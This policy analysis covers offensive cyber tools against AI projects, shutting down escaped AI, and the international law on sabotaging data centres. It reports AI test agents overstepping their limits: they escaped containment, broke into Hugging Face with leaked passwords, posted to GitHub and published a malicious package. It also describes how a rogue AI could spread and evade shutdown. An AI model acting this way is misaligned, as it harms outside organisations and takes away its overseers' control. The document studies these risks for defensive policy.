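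Supporters also argue that rivals keep the flaws they find secret, so unilateral disclosure would put the United States at a disadvantage. This argument is stronger if the United States and China rarely find the same flaws, because disclosing one would then seldom deprive China of anything, and keeping it secret would seldom leave American companies exposed to China. If they often find the same flaws, disclosure takes away a Chinese capability as well as an American one. AI may be increasing this overlap. In one version of the HoF-Bench test, all ten models found the same 21 flaws, although they differed in which harder ones they found.

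Disclosing a flaw puts even domestic systems at risk, because attackers can study the patch to work out what it repairs, then attack anyone who has not installed it. An AI developer may hesitate to interrupt a training run to update drivers on thousands of machines. Agencies can reduce this risk by warning the largest operators before the patch becomes public, though each additional person who knows about the flaw makes a leak more likely.

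AI developers have a further reason to want these flaws fixed, because they use much of the same software to confine models during tests. OpenAI's models escaped from one such test before breaking into Hugging Face. A flaw that a government kept secret in order to stop a reckless foreign project could also help an American model escape, which would increase the danger that the sabotage was supposed to reduce.

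This supports disclosing flaws by default in the libraries, drivers, firmware and cluster software that AI developers share. Agencies could still keep flaws in a target's private code secret, since doing so exposes few others. To keep a flaw in a shared component secret, an agency would have to name a specific dangerous project, show that it had no other way in, and agree to use or disclose the flaw within perhaps three months. A deadline that short would rule out most long-term access through shared software, a real loss for advocates of MAIM, who want data centres to remain vulnerable to sabotage.

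## Shutting down AI systems that have escaped control

A government might also want offensive capabilities in case an AI system escapes control. Suppose a model copied itself to computers in several countries, and neither its developer nor any government could direct it. Almost every country would be better off if it were removed. This reason for building offensive capabilities has less to do with rivalry than the others, because a state that destroyed the model would not be weakening a rival or protecting a lead.

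### What a shutdown would require

Like any other model, a rogue AI would need a copy of its weights, chips to run them on and usually a network connection. It might rent the chips with stolen money or break into machines without their owners noticing. Switching off the data centre where it started would then do little to stop it.

Responders would have to find the escaped system's copies, take away their chips and cut them off from one another. They would also have to replace every password and key the system had stolen, or a surviving copy could get back in. Private companies have most of the power to do this. A cloud company can suspend an account or switch off a machine, a network operator can block traffic, and the government of the country where the machines are can order either to act. A foreign agency would have to break in to do the same.

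Speed matters because the copies could multiply. If their number grows by a share *b* each day and responders remove a share *r*, the number falls only if

*r* > *b* / (1 + *b*)

If the copies increase by 25 per cent a day, responders must remove more than 20 per cent a day to reduce the total. If they remove 40 per cent a day, 100 copies shrink to about one in 16 days. If responders stop there, that one copy could become 100 again in three weeks. Denying the system new chips helps as much as hunting for copies, because it slows copying.

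*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) warns that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. The paper also finds that developers and governments have no clear threshold for treating a loss of control as an emergency.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

In 2025 Predd and colleagues at RAND tested how American officials might respond to a rogue AI. They ran a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency four times, with 50 participants in all, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts. The participants played the Principals Committee, the group of senior officials who advise the president on national security.

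In the first half, a huge cyberattack hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the participants learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents had spread around the world and were taking over factories.

The participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. They considered a Chinese attack an act of war, and would have responded forcefully to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. They could not mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time, so if they misidentified the attacker, they could have lost the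 partner they needed most. Uncertainty about further attacks also made them favour more aggressive responses.

Some measures required no access to a foreign network and made sense whoever was responsible. The participants wanted to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military systems, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and prepare to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

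Advocates of offensive tools can still find support in the exercise. Once they knew about the rogue AI, all four groups wanted to attack it but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics. All four also wanted a back channel to China, set up before any crisis. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the crisis had begun, but this was partly because RAND had written a scenario in which the AI had already spread everywhere.

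### Last-resort options

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three ways to counter an AI system that has escaped control. Vermeer assumes that the system has spread or soon will spread around the world, and that it threatens a catastrophe. He chose options that the United States might be able to use alone, quickly and worldwide.

**Nuclear explosions in space** would create electromagnetic pulses that could damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering just a tenth of the Earth's land with strong pulses would take about 150 explosions. Even then, the walls of data centres might protect the chips inside. The pulses could also wreck the power grids that people need to survive and fight back, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that this may not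 be a viable option.

**Shutting down the internet** could slow the AI's spread and make it harder for copies to coordinate. Vermeer considers disrupting the systems that direct traffic, disabling the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, and physically disconnecting major exchange points and undersea cables. The directory might be the easiest to disable, because American organisations run most of its central servers, but a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. A complete physical shutdown would be impossible in the time available, because the internet has too many alternative routes. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and it would disrupt finance, public safety and the communications that responders need to remove the AI.

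**Specialised AI tools** would do less damage to infrastructure. What Vermeer calls "digital vermin" would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, while a "hunter/killer AI" would search for the rogue AI and delete it. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other options, but they are highly speculative. A hunter under tight human control might lose to an opponent without such limits, and one with more freedom might itself escape control. A hunter would have the advantage that its owners could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power.

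Vermeer concludes that current tools may not be effective against a rogue AI that has already spread worldwide, so preventing one is essential. He also concludes that planning with other countries in advance could create better options than acting alone. He considered only global weapons, not local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, which he notes would probably be better wherever responders can identify specific targets.

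### The AI intrusions of July 2026

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 thought it might hold the answers to a test of their hacking skills. They ran on two models with some safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI's technical report, most of the activity came from a research model that the company never intended to release. The report and Hugging Face's own account give this sequence:

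- **27 June:** A monitoring tool flagged agents probing OpenAI's internal network. Staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.
- **5 July:** Investigators found that agents had taken control of an internal server that supplied software. They took it offline, and cyber tests resumed two days later.
- **8 to 13 July:** Agents reached the internet through another unknown flaw in the same type of server. They used passwords that people had left exposed online to help them break into Hugging Face. Within 13 hours, they went from running code on one part of its systems to administrator control over several groups of machines.
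- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced that it had found an AI intruder and removed it. It did not know which model was responsible.
- **19 and 20 July:** A separate alert led OpenAI's investigators to files containing Hugging Face passwords. They realised that their own agents were probably responsible, and stopped the tests.
- **23 to 29 July:** OpenAI shut down the research model and others in its family, and locked away their weights. It missed one little-used version until 29 July.

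Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own systems, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged, and OpenAI then stopped the agents at their source. Hugging Face repaired the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen passwords. It also reported the break-in to law enforcement, but the two companies ended it themselves.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's staff wanted AI to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder, but the safeguards on commercial models blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Fortune's *OpenAI says AI models escaped control hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the staff instead used GLM-5.2, a model with published weights from the Chinese company Z.ai. They had lacked a capable model for defence, which a government hacking tool would not have supplied.

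On 20 July OpenAI described another case, in which it had paused an unreleased model that escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Ten days later Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during earlier tests, though they had not escaped containment. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic and a testing partner had misunderstood each other and left internet access on, while telling the models that they were in a simulation. Alspach's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (2026) reports that one model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded.

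Anthropic found these incidents by searching old test records, and two of the three organisations had not known about them. It later found a fourth, from January 2026, that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The main failure in these cases was not noticing the intrusions, and a state would also have to notice an intrusion before it could attack anything.

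None of this shows that states need offensive tools, but these systems were easy to shut down. The OpenAI agents were trying to pass a test and ran on computers OpenAI controlled, so the company could stop them. A model that had moved to stolen chips would be much harder to switch off. Companies are building kill switches, but Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

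A counterattack could also have made matters worse. The agents routed some of their activity through a customer's machine at another cloud company and stored files in a stranger's account elsewhere, so an agency that struck back at the apparent source might have hit the customer or the stranger.

### Whether stopping a rogue AI requires offensive tools

The need to stop a rogue AI justifies offensive tools only if the people who control the machines cannot or will not switch them off. Even an AI that had locked a data centre's owners out of their network would still depend on electricity. Cutting the power is probably more reliable than out-hacking a system that may be better at hacking than any human.

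If the host government lacked the skill to respond, it could invite foreign experts to help. If it were too slow, agreements made in advance could save time. The hardest case is a government that refuses to act, perhaps because it thinks the warning is a trick or hopes to use the AI itself. If the danger were immediate, another state might attack without permission and plead necessity, an excuse that international law allows only in narrow circumstances. Offensive tools would be most useful in this case, but the risk of war would also be greatest, especially if the host had nuclear weapons.

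Preparing to shut down an AI that has escaped control would look much like preparing to sabotage a rival. If the AI needed thousands of advanced chips, an agency would want hidden access to the largest foreign data centres, where rivals also train their models. If the AI could run on scattered machines, the agency would not know in advance which ones to enter, so it would want secret flaws in widely used software, and the AI could exploit those flaws too.

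Other tools pose much less of a threat to rivals:

| Measure | Who can use it | What it could do to a rival's AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a model or closing its accounts | Developer or cloud company | Little, unless the rival depends on that company |
| Repairing flaws and replacing passwords | Owner of the network | Nothing |
| Cutting a data centre's power or connections | Its owner or host state | Nothing without their consent |
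| A program that recognises and deletes one particular model | Anyone with access to the machines | Little, unless someone redesigns it to delete the rival's model |
| Hunter/killer AI that spreads by itself | A state or a very capable company | Potentially as much damage as any cyberattack |
| Hidden access to foreign data centres | An intelligence agency | Disrupt any training run there |

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* argues that defences against rogue AI, if they could stop a superintelligence from doing harm, would also protect people from a hostile state or a company that used one to seize power.

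Governments have begun to prepare for such incidents. The US government's AI Action Plan calls for including AI in ordinary incident response, with portable equipment for response teams (Raunak and Cihon, *AI Incident Response*, 2026). In October 2026, three American agencies, including the NSA, listed ten practices for handling rogue AI agents (Townsend, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, 2026). The practices are voluntary, which may not be enough. If OpenAI had been required to stop any test in which agents probed its internal network, it might have ended this test two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

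Somani and colleagues recommend that developers rehearse emergencies, and that governments track computing resources and consider requiring companies to report incidents. States could also agree with one another on whom to call, what evidence would justify a shutdown, and which cloud companies must respond at any hour. The United States and China could warn each other about an escaped model through the channel their leaders discussed in May 2026. A developer could also give other countries the information they need to recognise its model, but it would have to avoid revealing how to copy the model.

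A government that still wanted a weapon against rogue AI could develop one jointly with other countries and let each use it on its own territory. The United States could offer China a program that deletes a specific escaped model, and China could inspect the program before running it. The United States could not offer hidden access to Chinese data centres in the same way, because China would close that access as soon as it learned of it.

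## What international law allows

No treaty deals specifically with sabotage of AI projects, so lawyers have to apply rules made for other purposes. The UN Charter of 1945 restricts the use of force. The Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, set out when a state has committed a wrong and how the injured state may respond. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of them as customary law, which arises from what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it.

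The best-known attempt to apply these rules to hacking is the Tallinn Manual 2.0, published in 2017. According to Jensen's *The Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2018), the CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated research centre in Estonia, hosted the work partly in response to a major cyber incident there in 2007. The manual presents its experts' own views and is not binding. *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026) counts only 37 states that have published their own positions. The *EU Statement* (EEAS, 2026), from the European Union's diplomatic service, puts the number above 100 by including the joint positions of the EU and the African Union.

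### Sovereignty

The first legal question is whether an operation breaches the target state's sovereignty, meaning its authority over its own territory. Sending saboteurs across the border without permission clearly does. Governments disagree about whether hacking from abroad does. In 2018 Jeremy Wright, then Britain's attorney general, said that sovereignty in cyberspace is a general principle and not a rule that a state can break. If he is right, sabotage by computer is lawful unless it breaks some other rule.

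Gary Corn and Robert Taylor, two lawyers with Pentagon experience, had already made a similar argument. In *Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, Michael Schmitt and Liis Vihul reply that sovereignty does prohibit some operations, and suggest that Corn and Taylor wanted to preserve the Pentagon's freedom to act. Most governments that have taken a clear position side with Schmitt and Vihul, but they disagree about how much harm it takes to break the rule. CCDCOE's *Sovereignty* collects their views:

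- **Canada** thinks forcing the victim to reboot machines or reinstall an operating system is probably no breach, but that significant harm requiring the repair or replacement of physical parts is one.
- **Germany** also counts some serious software failures, but not negligible effects.
- **France** considers any cyberattack by a state on French systems a breach.
- **China** considers unauthorised penetration of a network in another state's territory a wrongful act.

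New Zealand, by contrast, recently said that sovereignty does not prohibit every unauthorised intrusion, according to CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks*.

These differences matter for spying as well as sabotage. No general rule of international law forbids spying, and Canada says that cyber espionage does not breach sovereignty. Under China's position, breaking into an AI company's network to read its safety tests would be unlawful even if the intruder damaged nothing. If American agencies are right about Volt Typhoon, China has broken this rule many times.

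### Intervention

States may not coerce one another over matters each has the right to decide for itself, such as its political system or economic policy. *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), which the foreign ministry published in July, includes AI policy among these matters by stating that every country has the right to choose its own path of AI development.

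At a UN meeting that month, New Zealand said governments agree that coercive cyber operations are unlawful but have not settled when an operation becomes coercive, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026).

Corn and Jensen apply the rule to AI in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*. They ask whether the United States could lawfully sabotage the data China uses to develop AI, and they think the answer depends on what the United States wants to achieve. Corrupting the data may be coercive if the United States intends to dictate China's actions or take away a choice that is China's to make.

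A state that secretly slows a rival's training run and demands nothing may not be coercing anyone. If it damages the run and tells the rival government to give up fully automated AI research, it comes much closer to unlawful intervention. This is a problem for MAIM because sabotage must come with a message like that to deter.

### Force and self-defence

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the "threat or use of force" between states. CCDCOE's *Use of force* explains that the drafters rejected a proposal to extend the ban beyond armed force, so export controls and other economic pressure fall outside it. To judge whether a cyber operation counts as force, governments generally compare its "scale and effects" with those of conventional weapons. Operations that cause physical damage, injury or death are the clear cases. France, the Netherlands and Norway accept that an operation with no physical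 effects could also qualify. China's statement in CCDCOE's *National position of the People's Republic of China (2021)* urges caution in applying the law on the use of force to cyberspace, to avoid turning cyberspace into a new battlefield.

The ban on threats is a particular problem for MAIM because a state may not threaten force that it could not lawfully use. Finland holds that threatening a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could violate the Charter if the threat is precise and directed at another state. A government might therefore break the law just by publishing an escalation ladder that ends in missile strikes on a named rival's data centres. The ambiguity that Hendrycks and Khoja defend as good strategy would also make a violation harder to prove.

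A state may use force in another country with that country's consent, with authorisation from the UN Security Council, or in self-defence. China and the United States can each veto a Security Council resolution, so the council will not authorise an attack on either country's projects. That leaves self-defence, which requires an armed attack.

In a 1986 case brought by Nicaragua against the United States, the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks, which give a state the right to self-defence. CCDCOE's *Self-defence* calls the United States an outlier for treating any unlawful use of force as sufficient grounds. If American malware physically wrecked part of a Chinese data centre, China could cite the American position to justify a missile strike in response, although according to a Hoover Institution paper, China has traditionally read the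 right of self-defence narrowly.

The Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", but many governments and lawyers think a state may also act against an imminent attack. Some require the attack to be only moments away. Most of the Tallinn experts would let a state act once its adversary is clearly committed to attacking and the state would lose its chance to defend itself by waiting any longer. They would not allow an attack on a country merely because it might become dangerous later.

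### Three operations against a data centre

The table shows how the rules described so far would likely apply if one state sabotaged an AI project in another state, in peacetime and without that state's consent.

| Operation | Breach of sovereignty? | Use of force? | Armed attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quietly corrupting a training run | Disputed | Probably not | No, unless it leads to grave physical harm |
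| Disabling the cooling | Probably, if equipment breaks | Yes, if the physical damage is serious | Only if people die or the damage is extensive |
| Bombing the building | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly |

**Corrupting the training run.** Corn and Jensen think it unlikely that poisoning an AI system's training data would count as force, and they conclude that the United States could design such an operation without breaking the law, though they say they are not advocating one. In their summary, they test the operation against the rules on force and intervention but not sovereignty as a separate rule, which Corn has long denied exists. A lawyer who accepts France's or China's view would therefore reject their conclusion. Under Canada's test, much would depend on whether the engineers could restart from a clean checkpoint or suffered a more serious loss.

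Later consequences can change whether sabotage counts as a use of force. Corn and Jensen write that in the early 1980s the United States supplied the Soviet Union with sabotaged software that eventually led to a major pipeline disaster. If a company unknowingly used a corrupted model to run a power grid and people died, the sabotage could become a use of force. The delay would weaken that argument, because immediacy is one of the factors Schmitt proposes for judging cyber operations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Use of Force in Cyberspace*. But a saboteur who claims to be acting for safety should worry about this case, since a model with hidden faults may be more dangerous than a sound one.

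**Disabling the cooling.** If the chips switch themselves off before they overheat and restart when the cooling returns, the attack resembles Canada's example of a forced reboot. If the heat ruins them, the owner has to replace physical equipment, and most governments that treat sovereignty as a binding rule would call that a breach. A few ruined racks might not amount to a use of force, but a fire that gutted the building would. Stuxnet falls somewhere in between. Many lawyers consider it a use of force, but Corn and Jensen note that no state has said so. A cooling failure that cut a hospital off from its patients' records could cause deaths even if every chip survived.

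**Bombing the building** is a use of force, whatever the computers inside were doing. A very small strike, such as one drone that damaged an empty warehouse, might fall short of an armed attack. Most lawyers would say that the victim of anything larger could use necessary and proportionate force in self-defence. The UN Charter makes no exception for attackers who want to protect humanity, and China rejects even an exception for humanitarian intervention.

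### When the developer is a private company

A state gains no extra legal freedom by attacking a private company instead of a government. The clearest precedent is the hack of Sony Pictures in November 2014, before the release of *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill North Korea's leader. The hackers erased data, leaked unreleased films and employees' personal details, and forced the company offline for days, according to CCDCOE's *Sony Pictures Entertainment attack (2014)*. The FBI blamed North Korea, which denied involvement.

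President Obama treated the Sony hack as a matter between states. He publicly blamed North Korea, and *Sony's Nightmare Before Christmas* describes this as an unprecedented step for an American president after a cyberattack. He promised a proportional response, but called the hack "cyber-vandalism" and not an act of war. North Korea's internet failed for a time in December 2014. North Korea blamed the United States, but nobody has publicly shown who was responsible. The United States imposed sanctions in January 2015.

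Schmitt, who directed the Tallinn project, examined the case in Just Security's *International Law and Cyber Attacks*. He found that the operation was not an armed attack and probably not a use of force, and that disrupting a film company was not intervention. He still considered the operation a breach of American sovereignty if North Korea was responsible, because the computers were on American soil. By the same reasoning, sabotaging OpenAI or DeepSeek could breach the sovereignty of the United States or China, respectively. Governments would probably react more strongly than Obama did, since they value a leading AI developer more than a film studio.

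Private ownership of an AI project makes it harder for a state to justify an attack. A state that suffers an unlawful act may respond with countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make the wrongdoer comply with its obligations. Sabotage short of force could qualify, but only if the target's government had acted unlawfully first. A reckless AI project usually does not meet that condition.

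A state is not automatically responsible for a company's conduct. Under the Articles on State Responsibility, it is responsible for its own agencies (Article 4), for people acting on its instructions or under its direction or control (Article 8), and for conduct that it later adopts as its own (Article 11). Licensing a company or buying its products would not normally make the state responsible for what the company does.

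Even if the government ran the project itself, building advanced AI would not break any treaty. The International Court of Justice held in the Nicaragua case that international law limits how heavily a state may arm itself only if the state has accepted the limit. Corn and Jensen conclude that Chinese AI research usually would not be unlawful intervention against the United States, and so would not justify countermeasures.

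The best remaining argument rests on due diligence, a state's duty not to let people use its territory to harm other states. Suppose an escaped model was breaking into foreign networks, and the government of the country where it was running knew but did nothing. Under Schmitt's reasoning, an injured state could lawfully hack the machines running the model as a countermeasure against that government. The argument is much weaker for hacking a training run that has not yet harmed anyone. Countermeasures must also be proportionate, usually require notice, and may not involve force.

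Governments need no such justification for retorsion, the legal term for unfriendly but lawful acts. Refusing to sell advanced chips to a rival normally counts as retorsion, unless a trade agreement forbids it.

### Necessity

A state that is more worried about an accident than about an enemy would do better to plead necessity. Article 25 of the Articles on State Responsibility can excuse an otherwise unlawful act even if the target did nothing unlawful first. CCDCOE's *Plea of necessity* adds that a state can use the plea when a private group caused the danger, or when nobody knows who did. An American agency worried about a careless Chinese company would therefore not have to prove that the Chinese government controlled the company.

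The conditions are strict, however:

1. The act protects an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril.
2. It is the only way to do so.
3. It does not seriously impair an essential interest of the target state or of the international community.
4. The state that acts has not contributed to the situation.

Human extinction would be a grave peril, but a state that sabotaged an AI project to prevent it would also have to prove that it was imminent. The Czech Republic requires the evidence reasonably available at the time to establish the peril clearly, and the Netherlands requires the threat to be objectively verifiable. In 1997, ruling on a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube, the International Court of Justice said that even a distant danger can be imminent if it is certain and inevitable. It rejected Hungary's plea of necessity partly because the ecological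 dangers were too uncertain. Researchers disagree about how likely a loss of control over AI is, so a state would have trouble meeting this standard before a system had begun to escape.

The target would also argue that the saboteur had other options, such as sharing its evidence and asking the host government to intervene. A government that had tried this and been refused would have a better case than one that went straight to sabotage. China would add that its AI industry is an essential interest. The saboteur could reply that stopping the project protected the international community, including China's own people. This legal version of the safety argument would be convincing if the danger were well established.

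The last condition would be a problem for any country in the race. An American government that was pushing its own companies towards superintelligence at full speed would have contributed to the danger it complained about. To plead necessity credibly, it would have to restrain its own developers, which would also help show that it was acting for safety rather than rivalry.

Necessity also cannot excuse bombing, because it cannot excuse a breach of the most fundamental rules of international law, and lawyers often count the ban on force among them. France says any measures it takes on grounds of necessity would be peaceful. The plea could therefore cover, at most, corrupting a training run or temporarily stopping a data centre's cooling. It fits best where a model has already escaped and the country where it is running cannot or will not switch it off.

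### Whether a bid for dominance is an armed attack

Hendrycks and Khoja instead rely on self-defence, arguing that a bid for dominance can count as an act of war. But the Charter requires an armed attack, not an "act of war", and the attack must have occurred or, on the broader view, be imminent. Corn and Jensen consider it "extremely unlikely" that China's development of AI would meet that standard.

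The Tallinn experts' idea of a last chance can strengthen the argument. If a superintelligence could disarm every rival within days, a state that waited for the attack would have no defence left. That might justify acting early, but the experts also require the adversary to be clearly committed to attacking. Intercepted orders to use a model to disable another country's nuclear forces might show that commitment, but evidence that a rival was training a powerful model would not.

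Even that improved argument applies only to the danger that a rival will use superintelligence as a weapon. If the fear is that the rival will lose control of it, nobody is planning an attack, so self-defence does not apply. Safety advocates could then rely only on necessity, which does not permit the use of force.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as governments grasp what superintelligence would mean. Customary international law changes when enough states act differently and accept the new practice as lawful. In *Embodied artificial intelligence and jus ad bellum necessity*, Grimal and Pollard already propose allowing pre-emptive force against a grave threat that is latent but not yet imminent, a conclusion they call "undeniably controversial".

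The record on nuclear programmes gives Hendrycks and Khoja limited support. When Israel claimed self-defence after bombing Osirak in 1981, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter. Most governments said little when Israel destroyed a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007, but their silence is weak evidence that they thought the attack lawful. A new rule would also apply to everyone, so if the United States stayed ahead in AI, American companies would be the first to give a rival grounds to attack.

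### The UN's voluntary norms

In 2015 a group of UN experts agreed on 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. Wired-Gov's *UN Norms* calls them the high-water mark of UN cyber negotiations. Three of them bear directly on AI projects:

- States should not deliberately damage **critical infrastructure** that serves the public, or impair its operation, in breach of their legal obligations.
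- They should take reasonable steps to protect **supply chains**, and try to prevent the spread of malicious tools and harmful hidden functions in products.
- They should encourage people to **report software flaws** responsibly.

Each country decides which of its infrastructure is critical. A data centre that runs banking or hospital systems would probably qualify, but one that only trains models might not. China's July 2026 paper would extend protection to defence science, technology and industry, which could include AI projects with military links. The supply-chain norm is a clearer obstacle to sabotage, since a state that hid a fault in chips bound for a rival would break its promise to prevent such tampering.

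Since 2026, states have discussed these norms and the law in a permanent UN forum, the Global Mechanism. *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), summarises the forum's first substantive meeting, held from 20 to 24 July. Several countries raised the risk of disruption to data centres. A group of 33 states, including Brazil, Egypt, France and Germany, asked the forum to examine sovereignty, intervention, the use of force and self-defence. Israel warned against automatically applying rules made for the physical world. Some delegations asked the forum not to duplicate other UN work on AI, so sabotage of AI projects could easily be left out of both sets of talks.

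### When a data centre is a lawful target in war

Once an armed conflict has begun, a separate body of law governs what each side may attack, and it applies equally to both sides, whoever started the war. A data centre is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) explains that an attacker who cannot establish this must treat the building as civilian.

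Many data centres serve both soldiers and civilians. Using part of a site for targeting or military intelligence can make it a military objective, but the attacker must still take precautions and may not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage it expects. Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, argue that this will usually rule out bombing a shared facility, because a bomb cannot hit only the military servers. They judge that Iran's strikes on Amazon's sites in March 2026 were probably war crimes. Iran said the sites supported enemy military and intelligence activities, but Moffet and Travers found no public information to confirm this.

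Attacking a remote campus that only trains AI would put fewer civilians at risk, which is why Moffet and Travers want states to separate military computing from civilian computing. Hendrycks's advice to build large data centres far from cities might therefore make an attack on them easier to justify. The attacker would still need to show that the data centre had a military purpose. A contract to train a model for choosing targets could establish one, but a general fear that a commercial model might later be useful to an army should not.

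A data centre's engineers are harder to classify than the building. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, and UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* leaves open whether helping to run a data centre that also serves the military could count. Someone who adjusts a targeting system during a battle is much closer to the fighting than someone who repairs a cooling pump. An attacker planning to bomb the site while both are at work has to count the expected harm to the repairer when judging whether the attack is proportionate.

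## Sabotage as enforcement of an international agreement

A treaty could provide the consent that peacetime sabotage lacks. If the United States and China both banned superintelligence, each could agree in advance to let the other disable a secret project that breaks the ban. An attack could still hit the wrong target or start a war. A treaty also cannot bind a country that refuses to sign it, and the best-known proposal for enforcing a ban by force is aimed at such a country.

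### Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal

In his March 2023 article for TIME, Yudkowsky proposes a long list of measures that ends with force. Governments would first ban large training runs everywhere and indefinitely, with no exception for themselves or their armed forces. They would shut down the large clusters of AI chips and track every chip sold. If intelligence then showed that a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and should fear a war less than a breach of the ban.

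Yudkowsky soon added that he meant conventional weapons, and that he supports the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. But he would want members to strike even if the target had nuclear weapons and threatened to retaliate with them. His later essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* describes a hypothetical case in which North Korea steals chips and builds an unmonitored data centre. The United States and China would warn North Korea to shut the data centre down, and would destroy it if diplomacy failed. He doubts that North Korea would retaliate with nuclear weapons.

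Yudkowsky argues in the essay that force should be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". Taxpayers live under a threat of prison, for example, but it is bearable because they know they can avoid it by paying. He wants governments to state their threat of force bluntly because wars have started when a leader misjudged what others would fight over.

He also argues that isolated violence would achieve nothing, since stopping 5 per cent of AI research would only postpone the disaster slightly. He is writing about individuals, but the same reasoning applies to a state that sabotages one foreign project and continues its own. His 2023 article adds that China would need to see that the United States was not seeking an advantage. His proposal therefore gives little support to sabotage by a country that is still racing.

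Yudkowsky concedes that most agreements bind only their signatories and that a threat to strike a non-member would be extraordinary. He cites as a precedent Israel's raid on Osirak, which no treaty authorised and the Security Council condemned. The raid is evidence that a state will sometimes carry out such a strike, but not that an agreement would make it legitimate.

### What the draft treaty authorises

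In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues turned the idea into a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The draft bans training that takes more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP) and requires approval and monitoring above 10²². Members must also move any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips, into monitored facilities. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, governs the agreement.

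If one member suspects another, the draft provides for these steps:

1. **Questions.** The suspected member has 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to explain.
2. **Inspection.** The Council can order a short-notice "challenge inspection", and the host must admit the inspectors within 24 hours. Each country faces at most 20 a year.
3. **Penalties.** If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions".
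4. **Protective Actions.** These include sabotage by cyber operations, seizure of chips, and military attacks on AI hardware.

Article XII of the draft allows a member to attack only if it has "credible evidence" that someone, inside or outside the agreement, is working towards superintelligence in breach of its rules or is about to start. Except in emergencies, members must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. Any attack must be necessary and proportionate. The attacker must publicly name its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and may not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. The other members promise not to retaliate.

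These terms do much to separate safety from rivalry, because the attacker's own companies are bound by the same limits and the target knows what it has to do to end the attack. The Gladstone plan for delaying China included neither condition.

The weakness is that, on paper, fewer governments have to agree to bomb a suspicious data centre than to inspect it. An inspection needs the Council's consensus beforehand, but Article XII lets a single member attack on its own judgement, and the Council reviews the attack afterwards. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the Council acts by unanimous consensus. Unless the rules made an exception, China could therefore block an inspection of a Chinese site, and the United States could block a finding that an American attack was unjustified.

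The draft borrows challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverses the convention's rule that an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the governing council vote to stop it.

The September 2025 version of *Article XII* required the Council to report each review to a conference of all members. The November text omits this requirement, so smaller countries might never learn why the two superpowers approved an attack.

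Scher and colleagues answer that states will defend themselves whatever a treaty says, and that an explicit clause can at least set limits. They hope the short deadlines will persuade governments to wait for a ruling before acting.

### Moving the red line to chips

Abecassis, one of the drafters, had already proposed in his analysis for MIRI that states draw the red line at chip production or large data centres, not at automated AI research. Inspectors could then treat an unregistered cluster as a violation without knowing how capable its models are.

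To estimate roughly how much time the earlier line gains, suppose that each H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training.

| Size of cluster | Time to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|
| 16 H100s | About 5 years |
| 1,000 H100s | About 29 days |
| 100,000 H100s | About 7 hours |

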